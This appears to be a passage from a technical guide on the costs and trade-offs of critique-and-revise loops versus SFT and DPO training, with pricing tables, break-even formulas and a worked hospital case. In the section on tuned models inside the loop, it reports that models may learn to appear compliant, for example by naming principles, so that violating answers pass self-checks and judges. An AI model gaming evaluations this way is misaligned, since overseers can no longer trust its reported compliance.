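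A hospital wants help with discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. It can't use its old summaries for SFT, or prompts made from them for RLAIF, because its permission covers using records for a patient's own care, not for training, and the records must not leave its computers. Without these restrictions, training a model would make sense, since the hospital has hundreds of thousands of summaries written by doctors and its standard for them rarely changes. It could train on invented patients, but their notes would probably be tidier than real ones.

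For now, the hospital should run a loop with an open-weight model on its own machines. This doesn't require a data centre, since Giummarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.8 27B on an Apple computer. The editor should check each statement in the summary against the notes, and a doctor should approve the result. The hospital has to protect and delete the loop's logs as it would any other patient record. Meanwhile, it should ask to use a few hundred anonymised records for testing, which is a smaller request than permission to train. If permission to train comes later, the obvious next step is to use SFT on the doctors' own summaries and check that the trained model doesn't repeat passages from those summaries.

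A company with a popular writing app has millions of answers that users have rated thumbs up or thumbs down. It owns its model's weights, and its standards for a good answer change slowly. It has almost everything it needs for training, so it doesn't need a loop to make up for missing data. It should use DPO or RLHF, which improve the first answer without adding delay for the user.

A thumbs-up on one answer isn't a preference pair, so the company should show some users two answers to the same request and ask them to choose. It should also have experts check a sample of the ratings, because users may reward flattery or miss factual errors. A loop can supplement the trained model where rules change quickly, as in advice about a new tax, or where a mistake would be serious. If the app ran on a closed model that its provider wouldn't tune, the company couldn't train it on those millions of ratings.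 It could instead use them to choose between prompts and to test an editor, or it could move to an open-weight model and train that.

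## What the loop costs and when to train on its revisions

A critique loop costs little to set up but makes every answer more expensive. The cost of training comes mostly at the start, and each answer then takes a single model call. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many answers a team needs before its rules change. A team can also run a loop first and later train a model on the logged revisions.

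### Tokens and delay per answer

Providers of commercial models charge more for output tokens, which a model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. A loop uses a lot of input because the models must reread the request, the source material and the rules on every call.

Let $I$ be the length of that material in tokens, $L$ the length of an answer, $K$ the length of a critique, $q$ the share of versions that the editor sends back, and $N$ the largest number of rounds. If the loop stops when the editor approves, the average number of critiques per answer is

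$$m = 1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{N-1}$$

and the average number of revisions is $mq$. The models then read $R$ tokens and write $W$:

$$R = I + m(I+L) + mq(I+L+K)$$

$$W = L + mK + mqL$$

In both lines the first term is for the draft, the second for the editor and the third for the revisions. At a price of $a$ per input token and $b$ per output token, an answer costs $aR+bW$. The calls run one after another, so the delay is roughly

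$$T = (1+m+mq)\,t_0 + \frac{W}{u}$$

where $t_0$ is the wait before a call starts writing and $u$ is the writing speed in tokens per second.

These formulas assume that revisions are as long as drafts, that $q$ stays the same in every round, and that a program compares the versions. If the models reason before they answer, $L$ and $K$ in the formula for $W$ should include the reasoning, because providers usually charge for it as output and it can be longer than the answer.

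Bell and colleagues measured some of these quantities in the prompted loop they compared with Reflect-Reasoning. Across four models, critiques averaged about 300 tokens and revisions about 380. The loop revised 57% of drafts on average, but the share varied so much between models that a team should measure it before estimating a budget.

### A thousand letters at current prices

Suppose the tenants' charity supplies 3,000 tokens of rules, guidance and correspondence for each letter. Letters take 400 tokens and critiques 300, the editor sends back half the versions it reads, and the loop allows two rounds. Then $m=1.5$, and the loop uses 10,875 input tokens and 1,150 output tokens per letter, compared with 3,000 and 400 for a single draft.

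Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a strong model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, another strong model, costs the same, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

| Writer | Editor | Cost of 1,000 letters |
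|---|---|---|
| Cheap | None | $0.50 |
| Cheap | Cheap | $1.66 |
| Strong | None | $40 |
| Cheap | Strong | $60 |
| Strong | Cheap | $75 |
| Strong | Strong | $133 |

When either model both writes and edits, the loop costs 3.3 times as much as a single draft. Pairing a cheap writer with a strong editor costs more than having the strong model write the letter alone, because the editor has to read all the background. With these settings, that pairing would save money only on letters longer than about 1,100 tokens. The charity writes about a thousand letters a year, and at that volume even the most expensive option costs less per year than a few hours of a solicitor's time, so the charity should choose by quality.

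Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to reuse it. If every call starts with the same 3,000 tokens and gives the role instructions afterwards, the loop with strong models in both roles costs about $88 instead of $133. OpenAI also charges half price for work that can wait.

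If each call takes a second to start and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a single draft takes 9 seconds. The loop takes 26 seconds on average, and 41 when a letter needs both rounds. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which could bring the average down to about 12 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a letter, but it would in a live chat.

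### Measured overheads

Bell and colleagues counted tokens when they compared Reflect with their adapted version of Self-Refine on GPT-4.1-mini. The multiples in the table are relative to a single answer.

| Method | 12 unfamiliar principles | 3 familiar principles |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 742 | 159 |
| Reflect | 3,717 (5.0×) | 591 (3.7×) |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 (9.8×) | 4,502 (28.2×) |
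| Adapted Self-Refine, full | 20,744 (28.0×) | 9,267 (58.2×) |

With the shorter constitution, the full procedure used fewer than half as many tokens, but the multiple was higher (58.2 rather than 28.0) because a single answer used so few. Self-Refine's prompts also contain worked examples, which the model processes again no matter how short the answer is.

Combining these counts with the violation rates shows that each further step takes many more tokens per violation removed. On the 12 principles, Reflect removed one violation for about every 5,800 extra tokens. Moving from Reflect to one cycle of Self-Refine took about 18,400 tokens for each further violation removed, and moving from there to the full procedure took about 256,000. On the three familiar principles, which first answers rarely broke, even Reflect used about 215,000 tokens per violation removed, though that figure is very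 rough because so few violations changed.

The total number of tokens can be a poor guide to cost. In tests by Bell and colleagues, Reflect-Reasoning models, which draft, criticise and revise in one response, averaged 2,148 tokens per request, compared with 3,487 for the prompted loop. But 1,424 of the trained models' tokens were output, compared with 805 of the loop's. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does for all three commercial models above, the trained models cost about 17% more to run. They are cheaper only when output costs less than about 3.2 times as much as input. Much of the extra output came from one model, Qwen, whose final answers averaged about 1,300 tokens.

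### When training becomes cheaper

Li and colleagues compared the computation that TPO uses with the computation for their DPO training. They counted in PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 64,000 examples took about 72,840 PFLOPs, and TPO took about 9.3 for each request. The loop has therefore used as much computation as the training after

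$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3}\approx 7{,}800$$

requests. One request takes about 0.013% of the training total, slightly more than the "less than 0.01%" that Li and colleagues give. The charity would need nearly eight years to send that many letters, while an app with a million requests a day would reach the number in about 11 minutes.

Li and colleagues assumed texts of the maximum length for both methods, so the true totals are probably lower. Their comparison also leaves out several costs:

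- The trained model uses computation for each answer too. If one answer takes a fifteenth of the loop's computation, since TPO writes 15, the break-even point rises to about 8,400 requests.
- Collecting the training data took computation. The untrained model wrote five answers to each prompt. At 500 tokens per answer, and with the usual estimate of two operations per weight for each token, that adds about 22,000 PFLOPs and moves the break-even point to about 11,000.
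- Someone had to train the reward model. Both methods used the same one, so its cost cancels out here, but a loop with only written rules doesn't need one.
- Staff have to gather prompts, run the training and test the result.
- If a change in the rules requires retraining, the count starts again.

Because of the last item, a team should compare the break-even point with the number of answers it needs between rule changes, which may be far smaller than the total it will ever need.

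Computation is rarely the largest of these costs. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 51 hours to do 72,840 PFLOPs, or the work could be split across several chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that comes to about $150. A break-even point in money should therefore include everything spent before the first answer:

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{loop}}-c_{\text{trained}}}$$

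Here $F$ is the full cost of data, training and testing, and the two $c$'s are the costs per answer. Suppose $F$ is $5,000, mostly staff time, and an answer from the trained model costs as much as a single draft from the strong model. The loop with the strong model in both roles costs 9.3 cents more per letter, so training pays for itself after about 54,000 letters. A company that sends 10,000 letters a day would reach that number in under a week, while the charity would take about 50 years.

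But the trained model isn't always cheaper per answer. In September 2026, OpenAI listed fine-tuned versions of o4-mini at $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, or half that for customers who share their data. At the full price, a thousand single drafts would cost $18.40, about 11 times as much as running the whole loop with GPT-6 Luna. When $c_{\text{trained}}$ is higher than $c_{\text{loop}}$, training never pays for itself through lower running costs, so the only reason to train is to get better answers.

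### Turning the log into training data

A team that does expect to pass the break-even point can get most of its training data from the loop.

1. For each request, save the draft, every critique and revision, the version returned to the user, and the rules that applied at the time.
2. Discard records in which an independent check finds that the revision is no better than the draft.
3. For SFT, pair each request with the version returned. Include drafts that the editor approved straight away, so that the model also learns from easy requests.
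4. For DPO, use the returned version as the preferred answer and the first draft as the rejected one.
5. Leave the critiques out of both sets, and take out of the prompts any rules that the model should learn to follow without a reminder.

The trained model then learns to give the revised answer directly, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

The SFT example for Ms Ortega's kettle would consist of her message, the returns policy and the final reply. The house rules can be left out of the prompt, because the shop will probably always want one apology and a stated amount. The policy should stay in the prompt, because otherwise the model may memorise the 30-day limit and the shop would have to retrain it when the limit changes. Her message is a customer record, so the shop needs permission to train on it.

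Another option is to train on the whole record, as Reflect-Reasoning does. To encourage revision, Bell and colleagues removed enough approvals from the SFT examples to leave two revised drafts for every approved one. A team whose model usually writes sound drafts should keep more of the approvals. If the examples come with varied sets of rules, the team can keep changing its rules after training. The model still has to write out its critique for every answer.

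### Reflect's fine-tuning experiment

Bell and colleagues tried training on the revisions alone. They ran Reflect with the 12 unfamiliar principles on requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then trained one copy of GPT-4.1-mini with SFT on 1,664 revised answers and another with DPO on 1,364 pairs of a draft and its revision. GPT-4.1 again scored the answers from 1 to 5.

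| GPT-4.1-mini | Constitution in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 1.68 |
| Trained with DPO | No | 1.70 |
| Trained with SFT | No | 4.60 |
| Untrained, single answer | Yes | 4.55 |
| Untrained, with Reflect | Yes | 4.65 |

After SFT on fewer than 2,000 examples with no human labels, the model came close to the full loop by this measure. It did so in a single call, without being given the constitution.

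However, most of that gain didn't require training. With the constitution in its prompt, the untrained model scored only 0.05 below the SFT model. The experiment also can't show how much the revisions contributed, because the first drafts already followed most of the principles, and a model trained on those drafts might have scored nearly as well. Anyone repeating the experiment should train such a model for comparison. If it scores as well, they can skip the editor when collecting training data.

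The scores are also averages, so they don't show how often the tuned models broke a principle. The judge may have scored those models higher for naming the principles, a habit models can easily learn from examples.

### Why DPO changed so little

Bell and colleagues don't explain the DPO result. They count both trained models as improvements, but a rise of 0.02 is too small to matter.

One possible reason is that DPO training changed the weights too little. The learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of each weight update, was 0.1 for DPO and 2 for SFT, and the DPO run made about 680 updates, compared with about 1,660 for SFT. DPO normally uses a lower learning rate than SFT, so the setting isn't necessarily a mistake, but it may have been too low for so few pairs.

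The pairs are another likely cause. DPO's loss depends only on the contrast between the two answers, so making both ten times as likely would leave it unchanged. The writer had the constitution in its prompt when it wrote the draft, so both answers probably had the poetic framing and the several cultural perspectives that the principles call for. DPO could therefore teach the model little beyond what the revision added, such as a joke or a statement of confidence. SFT imitates the whole answer, so it also teaches the features that the draft and revision share.

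If this explanation is right, answers that the same model writes without the constitution would make better rejected answers. Judging by the average scores, the pairs would then contrast answers scoring about 1.7 with answers scoring about 4.6. Another remedy is to use SFT first and then DPO on the draft–revision pairs, which suit a model that already follows the rules but still has some faults. Bell and colleagues tested neither remedy, but a team could try both on a few hundred records.

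### Why the tuned models did worse inside the loop

Bell and colleagues report that their tuned models could give worse results within Reflect than an ordinary model. They had tried to prevent this by including the constitution in half of the SFT prompts. They suggest that the tuned models learned to sound as if they followed the principles, for example by naming them, so answers that broke the principles passed the self-evaluation step. Answers that nearly comply may also be harder to criticise.

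This could happen even if the training works perfectly. Suppose 20% of drafts break a rule and the editor catches and fixes 70% of those. Then 6% of the returned answers still break it. A model that imitates those answers will break the rule in about 6% of its drafts, in ways the editor has already missed. The same editor will find almost nothing to fix in the new drafts, but it can still make good drafts worse by flagging faults that aren't there.

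In Reflect, the tuned model also had to evaluate and criticise its own drafts, although its training examples contained only answers. Keeping the original model as the editor would avoid that problem, but catching the faults it missed would still require better tests or an editor from another model family.

### Filtering out the editor's mistakes

A bad critique in the loop spoils one answer, but training on the resulting revision can spread the mistake to answers that no editor ever sees. Random errors partly cancel out across many examples, but an editor that misreads a rule makes the same error every time, and the model will learn that error as the rule. If many of the editor's revisions were like the one that brought the Great Depression into advice about chores, a model trained on them would learn to do the same.

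The check in step 2 should come from a program or a different model family, since the original editor has already approved the revision. The team should also remove examples written under old rules, and phrases such as "in this revised version" that make sense only to someone who saw the draft. Finally, the team should check whether the preferred answer is nearly always the longer one, because DPO may then mainly teach the model to write more. The team can reduce that risk by dropping some of the longest revisions or adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

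Someone should then read a random sample. If a reader finds no bad examples among 100, the true share of bad ones is probably below 3%. That isn't low enough for a rule the model must never break, so a person or an exact test should check every example that involves such a rule.

### Testing the tuned model

The test requests should be ones the model has not trained on, preferably from a later period than the training data. A random split can put one letter about a dispute in the training set and another about the same dispute in the test set, so it's safer to split by date, for example by training on records up to September and testing on October's. The judge should be neither the editor nor the model that filtered the data.

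Four versions are worth comparing on these requests: the original model with the rules in its prompt, the original model in the loop, the tuned model alone, and the tuned model in the loop. If the tuned model alone does no better than the original with the rules in its prompt, training has saved some input tokens but hasn't improved the answers.

The team should also test skills that the training was not meant to change. Bell and colleagues ran such tests on the loop. With Reflect, GPT-4.1-mini solved 95.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.7% without it, and its accuracy on 500 general-knowledge questions fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. They did not run these tests on the tuned models, where the tests mattered more because training had changed the weights.

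If the tuned model passes, the team has to decide how many letters the editor should still check. Suppose training cuts the share of letters that the editor sends back from 50% to 10%. At the strong model's prices, a thousand letters would still cost about $88 with the editor, compared with $40 without it, because the editor has to read every letter to find the few that need work. Having the editor check a random one in 20 would bring the total to about $42. These checks would miss most individual faults, but they would show whether violations were becoming more common and supply new examples for the next round of training.
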